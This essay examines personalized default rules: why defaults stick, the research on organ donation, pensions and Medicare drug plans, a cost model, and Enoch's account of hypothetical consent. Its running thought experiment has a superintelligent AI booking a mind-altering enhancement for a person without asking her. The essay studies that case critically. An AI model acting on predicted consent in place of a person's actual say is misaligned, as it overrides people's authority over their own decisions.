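# Personalized defaults: setting each person's default to the choice they are predicted to make

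## What a personalized default is and what it tries to predict

A default is the outcome a person gets if they take no action. A new phone keeps the ring tone it came with until the owner picks another. If an American worker's contract does not mention dismissal, the employer may by default dismiss them for any reason. Many American employers put new staff into a retirement savings plan unless they decline, and 40 percent of private-industry workers now take part in such plans, according to *Nudges and Retirement Saving*, from the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER). An arrangement is opt-in if a person has to act to get something, and opt-out if they have to act to avoid it.

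Someone has to decide what happens to people who do nothing. The Harvard legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Impersonal Default Rules vs. Active Choices vs. Personalized Default Rules* (2012), calls them a choice architect, his term for anyone who designs the background against which others choose, whether a legislature, an employer or a website owner. Most choice architects use impersonal defaults, which are the same for everyone in a group. For example, an employer may put the same share of pay into savings for a 23-year-old graduate and a 61-year-old machinist, and the rate will probably suit at least one of them badly.

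One remedy is active choice, in which there is no default and the person must state a choice. A browser company could ask customers for a privacy setting when they first open the program, and let them do nothing else until they answer. A state could refuse to issue a driver's license until the applicant has either registered to vote or declined. Sunstein describes that scheme in *Autonomy by Default*, but he would rather register every eligible resident and let them opt out. Asking everyone about everything takes time, and people often answer technical questions badly.

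Sunstein's other remedy is the personalized default, which is set for one person using data about that person, who may reject it. In *Deciding by Default*, he argues that when choice architects are trustworthy, personalized defaults keep most of the advantages of active choice without the disadvantages. Personalization comes in degrees, from a separate default for each age band to one for each individual. Amazon's recommendations draw on a customer's history, but they aren't defaults, because a customer who ignores them buys nothing. In *Affording Choice*, a review of Sunstein's book on the subject, Ryan Doerfler imagines the full version, in which Amazon picks a customer's toilet paper and a dating site picks the dates unless the customer steps in. Different customers would then get different results by doing nothing.

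### Why defaults stick

If opting out is easy, a default ought not to matter much. It often does, and Sunstein gives three reasons.

The simplest reason people stick with defaults is inertia. Rejecting a default requires thinking about the question, and if the question is dull or technical, people keep putting it off. Sunstein cites a study of television audiences in which a 10 percent rise in one program's popularity brought a 2 to 3 percent rise in the audience of the next program on the same channel, even though viewers could change the channel by pressing a button.

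People also read a default as advice. They assume that somebody sensible chose it for a reason, and they go along with it when they have no information of their own. If this explanation is right, people who distrust the choice architect should opt out more. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) cites an experiment that found this.

The remaining cause is loss aversion. People dislike losing something more than they like gaining it, and the default determines whether a change is a loss or a gain. Sunstein once had about 150 law students imagine a job paying $120,000 a year. Half were told that they had two weeks of vacation and could buy two more by giving up salary; the median student would pay at most $6,000. The other half were told that state law already gave them the extra two weeks and that the firm wanted to buy those weeks back. Their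 median price was $13,000.

The size of these effects is less settled than textbooks suggest. In the best-known experiment, published by Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein in 2003, participants imagined moving to a new state and choosing whether to be organ donors. According to *The Limits of Defaults* (2021), 82 percent agreed to donate when donation was the default, 42 percent when it was not, and 79 percent when there was no default and they had to answer. In *Defaults versus framing* (2023), Chandrashekar, Adelina and colleagues ran a preregistered replication with a far larger American sample and got 73.5, 62.5 and 69.7 percent. The default still had an effect, but the gap between opt-out and opt-in was 11 points instead of 40. They also repeated a second classic experiment, on whether people want notice of future health surveys, and found no detectable effect of the default.

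The figures for people with no default allow a rough estimate of stickiness, the share of people who keep a default although they would have chosen otherwise if asked. In the replication, about 7 people in 100 ended up as non-donors under opt-in who would have said yes to a direct question. Under opt-out, about 4 in 100 ended up as donors who would have said no, a difference that could be due to chance. These are net figures from a hypothetical scenario. The opt-out default therefore came close to reproducing what people said when asked. Whether a default distorts people's choices depends on how close it is to what they want, and a personalized default is an attempt to match what each person wants.

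Jachimowicz and colleagues combined 58 datasets covering 73,675 people and found that in yes-or-no choices, an opt-out default raised uptake by about 27 percentage points. That average can mislead, because results varied enormously. Forty-six of the datasets showed a clear effect in the expected direction, ten showed none, and in two the default backfired. Effects were larger when the design suggested a recommendation or made the default feel like the status quo. The difficulty of opting out made no measurable difference, but it hardly varied across the studies. Governments do sometimes change it, as Chile did when it replaced a tick-box for refusing organ donation with a notarized statement.

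Defaults are one kind of nudge, or gentle steer, and a near-zero average effect across nudges in general is weak evidence about defaults in particular. The claim that nudges do not work at all goes back to a 2022 dispute over another meta-analysis, in which *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) corrected for journals' tendency to print positive results. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) gives their corrected average as 0.04 standard deviations, and a second team's as slightly below zero. But that average came from 447 effects of nudges in general, as the statistics blog Data Colada notes, and the original meta-analysis had reported that effectiveness varied with the technique. The organ-donor replication, whose plan was registered beforehand, is better evidence about defaults, and it shows a modest effect.

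The effect of a default can also fade. *The Limits of Defaults* cites a well-known finding that 86 percent of new employees joined a retirement savings plan when enrollment was automatic, compared with about 50 percent when it was not. But employees often withdraw their balances when they change jobs, and many opt out of automatic contribution increases. Accounting for both, *Smaller than We Thought?* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2024) estimates that automatic enrollment adds only 0.6 percent of income to saving in the long run.

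A default may have little effect on people who know what they want. In every American state, both spouses keep their own names at marriage unless they act, yet Sunstein reports that about 80 percent of women change theirs. In a British savings plan with an unusually high default contribution of 12 percent of pay, only about a quarter of members were still contributing at that rate after a year. Those who stayed tended to have lower incomes. Sunstein guesses that poorer workers either have too much else to worry about or trust their own judgment less. Under either explanation, staying at the default would not be a sign that they agreed with it.

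### Where the prediction comes from

Sunstein describes three sources for a personalized default. The most direct is the person's past choices on the same matter. An airline that knows where a passenger likes to sit and how she pays can fill in both and let her change them. It can also update these defaults as her habits change, in principle from hour to hour.

Choice architects can also use a person's choices in one domain to predict her choices in another. Someone who protects her privacy when she buys health insurance will probably want it protected elsewhere, so a website could set privacy-protecting defaults for her even if she has never expressed a view about privacy online. This prediction assumes that the same attitude lies behind both choices.

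Designers can also predict a person's choice from the choices of people who resemble her. Pension plans have long done this with age and income, giving a 60-year-old worker a different default mix of investments from a 30-year-old. Sunstein cites research on retirement plans finding that age-based defaults could raise the probability of enrollment in the default plan by 60 percent. This method doesn't require data on the person's own past choices, only facts about her that correlate with what people choose.

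Personalized defaults are familiar from everyday life. Spouses order for each other in restaurants, and friends pick the film. Sunstein regards knowing another person's defaults as a large part of being close to them, though he adds in a footnote that people often make significant mistakes about what their family and friends like.

### What the prediction is of

At one of those restaurants, a man is parking the car while his wife orders for him. He can change the order when he comes in. He has had the steak on every previous visit and would say steak if she telephoned him. Steak is his forecast choice, which is what he would choose if asked now, with the knowledge he has. But he has not seen the menu's note that the fish came in that morning. He prefers fresh fish to anything else, so he would order it if he knew. The fish is his informed choice, which is what he would choose if he understood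 the relevant facts and had thought the matter through.

He also thinks octopuses are too clever to eat, and would refuse the dish even if someone convinced him that he would enjoy it. But if his wife ordered it anyway and he ate it out of politeness, he might no longer mind eating octopus by the end of the meal and be glad she ordered it. Approving of an outcome afterwards in this way is called later endorsement. It would differ from both what he would have said on the telephone and what he would have said knowing all the facts, because eating the dish would have changed what he cares about.

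A wife who knew her husband perfectly could therefore be right in predicting three different dishes, and "she ordered what he would want" could mean she ordered any of them.

Sunstein wrote in the 2012 draft that a default should match what most people would choose if they had adequate information. He uses the same standard in the abstract of *Default Rules Are Better Than Active Choosing (Often)* (2017), where he asks whether a default would satisfy informed preferences. His sources of data fit that standard poorly. Airline bookings and past purchases record what people chose with the information they had, so they support a prediction that the man will order steak. Predicting that he would choose the fish if he were informed requires understanding why he orders steak and what he would trade it for. Sunstein suggests checking a default by its opt-out rate. If 2 percent of people leave option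 A and 50 percent leave option B, A is probably better. This check is sensible but limited, because people decide whether to opt out using the information they have, and inertia keeps some of them from opting out at all.

### Ana and Ben

These distinctions matter more in a harder case. Suppose a benevolent superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than humans in nearly every field, can safely improve human memory and reasoning. The procedure is an enhancement, meaning a change to body or mind intended to raise capacities beyond what health requires. Without asking people whether they want it, the system predicts that Ana would accept and Ben would refuse, so it books the procedure for Ana and withholds it from Ben. Either can reverse this by objecting, but neither does, and both predictions are correct.

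If the system has predicted Ana's and Ben's choices correctly, the usual complaint about defaults, that people keep options they would not have chosen, does not apply. Ana would have chosen her default anyway, so if anything is wrong with how she was treated, it is that nobody asked her. The same is true of Ben, whose case seems less objectionable only because doing nothing leaves his situation unchanged.

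The other targets cause problems sooner. A system that aims at informed choice can be right about Ana and still book a procedure she would refuse if asked today, perhaps because she has misunderstood what it involves. If she then fails to object, that might only be inertia. If the system aims at later endorsement, she will be giving her approval after the procedure has altered her reasoning. And if nobody has offered Ana enhancement before, she has no past choices about it, so of the sources Sunstein lists, the system can only extrapolate from her other decisions or from people like her.

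Ana's failure to object may not mean that she agreed. Austria presumes consent to organ donation, and Sunstein gave its consent rate in 2012 as 99.9 percent, against 12 percent in Germany, where donors had to sign up. Some of the Austrians counted as consenting must never have thought about it. In *Autonomy by Default*, Sunstein argues that defaults as such do not intrude on autonomy, and that nobody need ask an employee whether the printer should use both sides of the paper. But he thinks certain losses, including parts of one's own body, may require explicit consent, and he leaves open which cases do. Ana gives up no organ and stands to gain a good deal, but the procedure alters her mind, which may also require explicit consent.

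Sunstein (2014), in *Choosing Not to Choose*, reports that most respondents rejected "predictive shopping", in which sellers use data on past purchases to predict what customers will want and supply it without waiting for an order. This suggests that people place some value on choosing even for purchases as minor as groceries, though it doesn't prove that predictive shopping wrongs anyone.

Ana has the outcome she would have picked, and she could have refused it, but she never picked it, so it is unclear whether she chose it. The philosopher David Enoch distinguishes non-alienation, which means living a life that fits your own deep commitments, from sovereignty, which means having the actual say over what is yours to decide. A correct prediction might well secure Ana's non-alienation, but it is much less clear that a veto she never used gives her sovereignty.

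## The case that personalized defaults serve people best

Sunstein favors personalized defaults because he wants people to get what suits them without spending much time filling in forms. On that view, asking Ana to choose is worthwhile only if it gets her a better outcome or she would like to be asked.

### The cost of deciding and the cost of error

Sunstein compares arrangements by the time and effort people put into deciding and by what they lose if they end up with the wrong thing. Companies also have to explain the options, and they may pass that expense on in higher prices. Active choice reduces errors when people know what they want, while an impersonal default saves them time.

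Sunstein prefers one default for everyone when a question is confusing, people would rather not answer it, and most of them need the same thing. He would ask people to choose when the subject is familiar and tastes differ, as with ice cream or sneakers. He claims that accurate personalized defaults avoid the trade-off between a single default and asking, and "produce benefits without real costs".

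Sunstein also draws on the economist Esther Duflo's observation that the richer people are, the less responsibility they need to take for their own lives, because others have already arranged things well for them. The poor have to arrange far more for themselves. He adds that having things arranged can even promote autonomy, since it frees people to spend their time on other matters. This is convincing for phone settings but less so for enhancement, which Ana may want that free time to think about.

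His claim depends on accurate predictions, and for some choices the data needed to make them don't exist. A company selling a customer her first computer, for example, has no record of the privacy settings she prefers.

The choice architect also has to be trustworthy. A government could count everyone who doesn't vote as a supporter of the incumbent, and a hotel company could give a guest a free night and then enroll them in a program that costs $15 a month. Sunstein accepted free three-month magazine subscriptions from his credit card company. For many years he paid for magazines he didn't like, and he cancelled them only when he was about to take a pay cut to work in government. He thinks competition and elections keep many choice architects honest, though competition works poorly when customers can't see what they are paying for.

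Finally, people must be able to opt out. Sunstein treats this as a safeguard against bad defaults, and it is one, but his own example of bank overdrafts shows that when opting out is easy, those who profit from it can easily talk people out of a good default. In 2010 the Federal Reserve barred American banks from charging overdraft fees to customers who had not signed up for overdraft coverage. Banks then let customers sign up by pressing a button on a cash machine, and one bank worded its form so that "yes" meant keeping the account working as before. Large numbers of customers gave up the protection.

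### Contracts and wills

Sunstein says little about how a legal system would run such defaults. In *Personalizing Default Rules and Disclosure with Big Data*, Porat and Strahilevitz (2014) worked out a scheme for contracts, inheritance and several other areas of law.

Inheritance is a simple case. When someone dies without a will, the law divides the estate by a fixed formula. One body of research found that 55 percent of married fathers left everything to their spouse, compared with 34 percent of married mothers. One explanation is that men are more likely to remarry, so mothers worry that a widower will spend the money on a second family. If the law used different formulas for men and women, more estates would go where the dead person wanted. A more ambitious version would compare the person's lifetime of purchases with those of people who did write wills, and divide her estate as the most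 similar people divided theirs. People can opt out by writing a will while they are alive, but many of those the rule would apply to never get round to thinking about it.

For contracts, Porat and Strahilevitz propose paying a million Americans to be "guinea pigs", who would get plenty of information about contract terms and enough time to think about them before choosing. Each of the other 314 million would then get, by default, the terms chosen by the guinea pigs most like her. She could look at her profile and ask for changes. A cheaper version would send people questionnaires about their habits and general preferences.

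The guinea pigs' choices are closer to informed choices than the purchase records Sunstein would use. Porat and Strahilevitz accept that careful choices might differ from the snap judgments of similar people. If so, they expect consumers to be less certain about what their contracts contain but more satisfied with the terms. A superintelligence could do something similar for Ana by offering enhancement to a million volunteers, explaining it to them thoroughly and giving her whatever the volunteers most like her chose. Her lack of past choices about enhancement would then no longer matter. She would still be relying on other people's deliberation, and on the assumption that she resembles them in the ways that determined their choices.

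An example from Porat and Strahilevitz shows that a person's predicted choice can be very different from what they would say they want. Dana researches every purchase and never returns anything that works. Jim buys on impulse and often sends things back. If both have the right to return a television, the shop recovers the cost of returns through its prices, so Dana helps pay for Jim's returns. Porat and Strahilevitz conclude that the efficient default probably gives the right to Dana and denies it to Jim, who uses it so often because other customers subsidize him. Jim would surely say yes if the shop asked whether he wanted to be able to return the television. But they are predicting whether he would buy that right at its full price, and nobody has ever offered it to him at that price.

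To the complaint that personalized defaults stereotype people, they reply that every default relies on statistics. An impersonal default treats each person as typical of the whole population, while a personalized one uses a smaller and more similar group. They agree with Sunstein that the state should not presume that brides want their husbands' names, even though most take them, because such a rule would reinforce an unequal custom. But they are open to a rule that draws on many facts. Suppose 98 percent of white women who left college, shop at Walmart and eat at a particular restaurant chain took their husbands' names, and only 7 percent of Asian American women with a certain degree and a taste for yoga did. The state might then reasonably set different defaults for the two groups. This answers the charge of inaccuracy, but it does little for women in the remaining 2 percent of the first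 group, whose names would change by default partly because of where they shop and eat.

Porat and Strahilevitz, two of the strongest supporters of personalization, accept that some legal protections may matter so much that only an explicit waiver should remove them, however confident the prediction. They suggest that the rule requiring landlords to keep homes habitable might be one. Society may prefer to have some tenants pay for a protection they don't want rather than have others unexpectedly lack one they badly need. Protection against having one's mind altered seems at least as strong a candidate. If it also requires an explicit waiver, the system could not treat Ana's silence as consent, even if it were certain what she would say.

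People might also manipulate their profiles to get better terms. A Canadian credit card company found that customers who bought carbon monoxide detectors, or felt pads to stop chairs scratching the floor, were unusually likely to repay their debts. Once that became known, anyone planning to apply for a mortgage could buy felt pads to look more reliable. Porat and Strahilevitz reply that faking a way of life is expensive and hard to keep up, and that a false profile would bring unsuitable defaults elsewhere. It would usually be easier to ask for a different contract term. They also expect companies to keep their formulas secret, but this conflicts with letting people inspect and correct their profiles, because a person can hardly check a prediction without knowing what it is based on.

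Privacy is a harder objection for Porat and Strahilevitz to answer, because their scheme requires extensive tracking, and they admit that strict European data rules could prevent it. They suggest personalizing privacy defaults too. If a woman resembles test subjects who refused online tracking, her browser would refuse it by default. That would help, since few people change such settings; only one American consumer in 200 opted out when a rule let companies share their financial information. But someone would have to collect data about her before predicting that she would refuse tracking. Porat and Strahilevitz also concede that a merchant who knows a customer is anxious about risk could overcharge her for reducing it, and that such pricing is harder to detect when everyone gets different terms.

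A default based on someone's past may also fit her badly once she changes. One study followed people from age 33 to 42 and found correlations of about 0.8 between their earlier and later personality scores, which suggests that personality is very stable over that period. Over several decades, however, some studies found correlations of only 0.20 to 0.38 for some traits. Someone who has changed could reject personalized defaults altogether, or even ask for the ones that would apply to a sensible third party, such as the consumer advocate Ralph Nader.

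In *Consumertarian Default Rules*, Strahilevitz and Luguri (2019) later proposed a simpler scheme, in which courts fill gaps in consumer contracts with whatever consumers in general expect. They acknowledged that sorting consumers into like-minded groups might be more efficient, but it would cost courts more and lead to mistakes, especially because people in a lawsuit have reasons to misreport what they expected. Their survey of American adults about how technology companies handle personal data found broad agreement on many questions. When most people expect the same thing, making a separate prediction for each person adds expense with little benefit.

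### Systems that employers and governments have tried

In 2002 a large non-profit employer replaced its traditional pension, which pays a set income, with individual retirement accounts, whose value depends on contributions and investment returns. Existing employees could choose between the two once and could not change their minds later. Those who did nothing moved to the new accounts if they were under 45 and kept the old pension if they were 45 or older. Goda and Manchester studied the switch in *Incorporating Heterogeneity into Default Rules for Retirement Plan Selection* (2010), using the jump in the default at age 45. Employees just below and just above that age should want much the same thing, so a sudden difference in the plans they ended up with must come from the default. They found that it raised the probability of enrolling in the default plan by 60 percentage points. (Sunstein's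 draft gives this as 60 percent, which would normally mean a smaller effect.)

For about 60 in every 100 employees around age 45, a small difference in age decided which kind of pension they would retire on. This shows how strongly the default affected their choices, and it raises doubts about how well the default suited employees near the cut-off. It also allows a rough estimate of how many people keep a default they would not have chosen. If employees who acted picked what they would have picked when asked, then on average about 60 percent of those defaulted into the plan they would not have picked would have kept it, even though the choice was permanent. In the peer-reviewed version, Goda and Manchester solve a model for the best default rule and conclude that considerable gains are possible if defaults vary with people's observable characteristics.

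A default predicted from a person's own records should suit that person better than one chosen without them. In 2006 Medicare, the American public health insurance program mainly for people over 65, began to cover prescription drugs through competing private plans. The government assigned many low-income members to plans at random, partly to stop any one plan from getting too many of the sickest patients. Members could switch plans, but a member whose plan did not cover her medicine had to pay the full price, change drugs, get an exception or go without.

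*The Role of Beneficiary-Centered Assignment for Medicare Part D* (Hoadley, Summer and colleagues, 2007) describes how Maine tried to improve on the random assignment to drug plans of people who were in both Medicare and Medicaid, the program for people with low incomes. The state compared three months of each person's prescriptions with the drugs that ten plans covered. One person in four was in a plan that covered less than 60 percent of their drugs. The state moved everyone whose plan covered less than 85 percent, and sent each of them a letter with a number to call if they objected. People whose plans were adequate but not the best available got a list of better ones and were moved only if they asked.

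Officials in states that had tried such matching told Hoadley and colleagues that it cost little, did not disrupt the market and gave people better access to their usual drugs. The officials were judging their own programs, so their claims deserve some caution. Connecticut instead left the decision to its residents. It sent 65,000 people vouchers for a pharmacist's free help in choosing a plan, and most people never used theirs. Some were probably happy with the plan they had, but random assignment is unlikely to have suited nearly all of them.

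Maine's personalized default is the best real example of Sunstein's proposal working as he describes. People's own records supported the prediction, few people enjoy comparing lists of covered drugs, and anyone could refuse by telephone. The prediction was also unusually easy. It required no theory of anyone's deepest values, since someone who takes a heart drug in March will probably want her insurance to pay for it in April.

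Yuting Zhang and her colleagues later simulated a similar approach nationally. They used records from 2008 and 2009 to match low-income members to plans by their medication needs, according to Pitt Public Health's *Simple change to Medicare Part D would yield 5 billion in savings*. Fierce Healthcare's *Changing Medicare Part D could save $5B* reported that matching could have saved $5 billion in 2009 and cut the share of prescriptions needing a utilization review, an extra check by the insurer, from 29 to 20 percent. The government would have received most of the savings, because these patients pay only a few dollars for each covered drug in any plan. A default designed to minimize public spending may also suit patients, but it isn't a prediction of what they would choose. Medicare officials thought that changing the assignments would require a new law, according to KFF Health News' *Medicare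 Could Save Billions By Scrapping Random Drug Plan Assignment*.

### When a prediction beats a question

Sunstein's two costs can be put into a simple model. Suppose a person faces two options, one of which is right for her. A system makes the right option her default with probability *a*, its accuracy. If the default is wrong, she keeps it with probability *s*, the stickiness, and loses *L*. Otherwise she opts out, at a cost of *k*. A wrong default therefore costs her *sL* + (1 − *s*)*k* on average. If the system asks her instead, she spends *c* on deciding and gets it wrong with probability *e*, so the average cost is *c* + *eL*. Personalization is better when

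(1 − *a*)(*sL* + (1 − *s*)*k*) < *c* + *eL*

Suppose that for a fairly minor choice, a wrong outcome causes a loss of 10, and deciding and opting out each cause a loss of 1. Suppose also that people keep a wrong default 80 percent of the time and choose wrongly 5 percent of the time when asked. The average loss is then 8.2 from a wrong default and 1.5 from asking. Personalized defaults do better than asking if they are wrong in less than 1.5/8.2 of cases, or about 18 percent, so their accuracy must be above about 82 percent.

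If the loss rises to 1,000, a wrong default costs 800.2 on average and asking costs 51, so accuracy has to exceed about 93.6 percent. When *L* is very large, the costs of deciding and opting out become negligible, and the personalized default does better than asking if (1 − *a*)*s* is smaller than *e*. With these numbers, the required accuracy never goes above 93.75 percent, which seems surprisingly lenient for a decision as serious as enhancement.

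The accuracy requirement is lenient because of people's 5 percent error rate. People can make errors if the right option is the informed choice, since they may misunderstand the facts. But if the right option is the forecast choice, which is whatever a person would say if asked, her error rate is zero by definition and the required accuracy is much higher.

| Loss from a wrong outcome | Accuracy needed if people err 5% of the time | Accuracy needed if their answer is right by definition |
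|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82% | 88% |
| 100 | 93% | 98.8% |
| 1,000 | 94% | 99.9% |

So when the stakes are high, a system that aims to give people what they would say has to be almost perfect before it should stop asking them. Whether any system comes close is an empirical question, but in the model even a perfect one would gain little. Suppose the system predicts Ana's answer with certainty. It saves her the effort of answering, which counts as a loss of 1, on a decision where a mistake counts as a loss of 1,000. It can't save her from a mistake, because it would copy any mistake she would have made. If Ana would give up an afternoon to be asked about changes to her own mind, and the question would take an afternoon, then asking her is better by Sunstein's own method. He allows for this when he says that active choice may be best if people would prefer to choose.

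A system that aims at informed choice can do much more good, but in a different way. Suppose it always predicts correctly what people would choose if they understood the facts, and 5 in 100 would choose differently today. If these 5 keep an unwelcome default at the usual rate of 80 percent, 4 of them will stay with the better option out of inertia and 1 will opt out. Apart from the time saved, the whole benefit comes from those 4 people, who have something they would have turned down if asked. The strongest argument for personalized defaults at high stakes is therefore that people choose badly. That may be true, but it means the system does the most good when it departs from what people would say, so its supporters can't also claim that it only gives people what they would have picked anyway.

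Readers of accuracy claims can easily confuse the two standards. The 94 percent test concerns informed choices, so a system that correctly predicts what people would say 95 percent of the time can still fail it. If people's own answers differ from their informed choices 5 percent of the time, and the system's errors are unrelated to theirs, the system will match the informed choice only about 90.5 percent of the time. The designer may never notice this shortfall, because past choices are usually the only record available to test against.

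The figures also depend on how many people keep a wrong default. People might pay more attention when more is at stake, although the case of the employees who had to choose a permanent pension suggests otherwise. If only 10 percent kept a wrong default, an accuracy of about 50 percent would be enough to beat asking at a loss of 1,000. The forecast standard would still require about 99 percent.

### What people stop learning

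Sunstein concedes in a footnote that personalized defaults do not promote learning. Someone who has to pick a health plan may learn what a deductible is, which won't happen if the plan is picked for them. He thinks active choice may be better where learning is possible and important.

His framework can take this into account. Suppose that choosing one investment for herself lowers a person's error rate on later ones from 5 to 4 percent. If a mistake costs 10, she saves 0.1 on average with each later choice, so if making the first choice cost her 1, she recovers that after ten more. Someone who compares defaults with active choice one decision at a time will miss this benefit and recommend too many defaults.

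The objection is limited, though, because practice at choosing investments improves a person's outcomes only if she keeps choosing them. If an accurate system will always choose for her, she loses nothing financially by never learning, just as most drivers lose nothing by being unable to repair a gearbox. Porat and Strahilevitz present this as an advantage of their scheme, in which the guinea pigs read the fine print so that others don't have to. Never learning does matter if the system fails or becomes untrustworthy, since people who have never chosen would struggle to notice. It also matters if the ability to run one's own life is valuable apart from the results, a value the cost model cannot measure.

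The Oxford philosopher Philipp Koralus makes a broader version of the complaint in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025). He argues that modern life gives people more decisions than they can handle alone, so refusing help from AI would leave them ineffective. But he also argues that if AI systems frame most of people's choices, their priorities will come less and less from themselves, and they will live by "autocomplete". He is especially worried about scale, because a few AI systems guiding millions of people could suppress the trial and error by which a society discovers that its experts were wrong. By contrast, when one employer sets a pension default, its staff can compare experiences with people elsewhere.

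Koralus also attacks Sunstein's frequent defense that choice architecture is inevitable, so the only question is which kind to have. Koralus points out that old cities have layouts nobody planned, and that it would be odd to conclude from this that urban planning is inevitable. The point has some force against personalized defaults, because although something must happen to people who do nothing, nobody has to study each person to decide what it will be. Koralus does accept that people couldn't cope if every default were replaced by a question.

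His criticism applies most clearly to systems that steer people toward someone else's idea of a good life. If a system accurately predicts what Ana would say, it follows her own priorities, or at least her current ones. The complaint about learning still applies, because Ana gets her answer without working it out.

Koralus would rather have AI systems that ask people good questions and help them think. Such help would also weaken the case for deciding on people's behalf, because they would make fewer mistakes when asked. A superintelligence that knows Ana well enough to predict her choice could probably also explain enhancement to her clearly and correct her misunderstandings. Suppose that with this help people chose wrongly only 1 percent of the time instead of 5. In the cost model, at a loss of 1,000, a prediction would then have to be about 98.6 percent accurate to beat asking, up from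 94.

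## The case that a correct prediction respects the person's own values

Sunstein defends personalized defaults by pointing to what people gain from them. Another possible defense of booking Ana's procedure is that the system respected her by doing what she would have agreed to. This defense relies on what philosophers call hypothetical consent, which a person did not give but would have given under stated conditions. Doctors rely on it when they treat an unconscious stranger, and most people think they are right to. Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, asks why it should matter and concludes that it can serve one of the purposes of real consent but not another, and Ana's case involves both.

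### Two objections to hypothetical consent

When you give consent, you use a power. If you tell a neighbor that she can borrow your car, you make it all right for her to take it. If you haven't told her so, you haven't used the power, and it is hard to see why it should matter that you would have. Enoch compares appealing to hypothetical consent to telling a thirsty person that there would have been water if things had been different. In the 1970s the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin raised a similar objection to John Rawls, who had argued for principles of justice on the ground that people would agree to them if they did not know their own place in society. Dworkin said that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all, not even a weak one.

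The other objection is that hypothetical consent is only a by-product of whatever really justifies the act. An unconscious patient would agree to a blood transfusion because, among other things, she wants to live. But her wish to live already gives the doctor a reason to treat her, so her imagined agreement seems to add nothing. Enoch sets this out in steps:

1. The transfusion is permissible because the patient would have consented.
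2. She would have consented because of certain reasons, such as her wish to live.
3. If A holds because of B, and B holds because of C, then A holds because of C.
4. So the transfusion is permissible because of those reasons.
5. So her hypothetical consent does nothing to justify it.

If this is right, it adds nothing to say that Ana would have agreed, either. Suppose she would accept enhancement because a better memory would help her finish a book. The system would then be acting because enhancement would help her, and she would have had about as much say as a child whose parents give him vitamins.

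### Enoch's replies

Enoch accepts the by-product argument as far as step 4 but rejects the last step, using an analogy with scientific explanation. Several different physical structures can make a substance soluble in water. If a biological process happens because a substance is soluble, then solubility explains the process better than the particular structure does, since any of the other structures would have had the same result. Similarly, a patient might want a transfusion because she fears death, enjoys life or has a philosophy paper to finish, and the doctor doesn't need to know which. If treating her is permissible whenever she would have agreed, whatever her reasons, then the fact that she would have agreed matters in its own right.

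This reply may work for what people would say if they were conscious or well informed. Enoch is more doubtful about what they would say if they were rational, because asking what a rational person would accept may already be asking which reasons are good. A system that aims at Ana's informed choice could have the same problem. The decision is recognizably hers if the system predicts what she would decide once she knew the facts, but if it counts her as having thought the matter through only when she reaches an answer it classes as sensible, the system's standard determines the result.

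Enoch answers Dworkin's objection by asking why anyone wants real consent. People want water because it quenches thirst, which imaginary water can't do. But if hypothetical consent sometimes serves the same purpose as real consent, it can replace real consent in those cases.

Enoch looks for such a purpose by imagining two patients who need blood to survive. A Christian Scientist refuses it because of her religion, and a man refuses it because needles terrify him. Both are now unconscious. Enoch thinks doctors may give blood to the man, but he finds it more troubling to give it to the Christian Scientist, even if survival would be equally good for both.

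Enoch explains the difference by the place each refusal has in the person's life. The Christian Scientist identifies with her refusal and wants to keep it, while the man would be glad to be rid of his fear. Giving her a transfusion therefore attacks something central to who she is. Enoch takes this test, which looks at people's desires about their own desires, from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. A forecast of what the two would say can't explain the difference, because both would have refused. Asking what they would say if they were rational doesn't help, since we can suppose that both would then accept. Later endorsement doesn't explain it either, because Enoch thinks the Christian Scientist's case stays troubling even if she would be happy afterwards to have had the blood.

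One purpose of consent is to protect people from alienation, and hypothetical consent can do this too if the hypothetical conditions bring out what the person is deeply committed to. A system that only predicts what people would say can miss those commitments. If it correctly predicted that the man would refuse the blood and withheld it, he would die because of a fear he wishes he didn't have. Ben might turn down enhancement because he believes in living with the mind he was born with, or because he can't bear hospitals. The prediction would be correct in both cases, but if he merely hates hospitals, leaving him alone protects nothing he deeply cares about.

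Enoch also imagines a devout Christian Scientist who, if he were awake, would lose his nerve and ask for a blood transfusion against his deep commitments. Enoch isn't sure what doctors should do if this man is unconscious. He suspects the case differs both from one where a believer would refuse and from one where a nonbeliever would accept. This suggests that what people would say matters a little, even when it conflicts with their deepest values.

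Consent also protects sovereignty, a person's authority over their own decisions. Enoch imagines his daughter keeping the salt away from him at dinner because she worries about his health. He has no deep commitment to salty food, so she isn't alienating him from anything. But if he understands the risk and insists, the decision is his and she should pass the salt, even if he would decide otherwise under other conditions. Enoch thinks Dworkin's remark is exactly right about sovereignty. He adds that a dictatorship whose policies suited everyone's deep commitments would still be a dictatorship.

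### What this means for Ana

Suppose Ana has spent years on mathematics that is slightly too hard for her, and would see a better mind as something she has always worked toward. Booking the procedure would then fit her deep commitments, which on Enoch's account counts in favor of booking it. Suppose instead that she would say yes only because her colleagues have all had it done and she is embarrassed to be left behind, a feeling she dislikes in herself. The system's prediction would be just as accurate, but booking the procedure would alter her mind to satisfy a desire she would rather not have.

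Ana's sovereignty is harder to assess. In the salt example, the father has made a decision and his daughter overrides it, whereas Ana has decided nothing and can stop the procedure by objecting. Enoch says in a footnote that for a transfusion, the absence of an objection may even be enough in suitable conditions, but that sex requires much more. One difference he gives is that a transfusion serves a powerful purpose, the patient's own good. Enhancement is also for Ana's good, but she will be fine next week without it, so there is much less reason to go ahead just because she hasn't objected.

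Another footnote contains an example from the philosopher Japa Pallikkathayil that fits Ana better than the salt does. A colleague who is away from his office would gladly lend you a book if you asked, but he would resent your taking it without asking. You can predict his answer correctly and still offend him by acting on it. Ana may feel the same way about her mind, in which case correctly predicting that she would say yes is little help in deciding whether to proceed. Enoch suggests that in such cases we should ask what an ideal adviser would recommend doing to the person as she actually is. A superintelligence could try to do this, but it would have to predict both how Ana would answer and how she would feel about not being asked.

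Enoch also says he is not writing about politics, and warns that we may not want a state to judge which of its citizens' commitments are deep. A superintelligence that books procedures for a whole population looks more like a state than like a doctor with one patient.

### How medicine predicts what patients would choose

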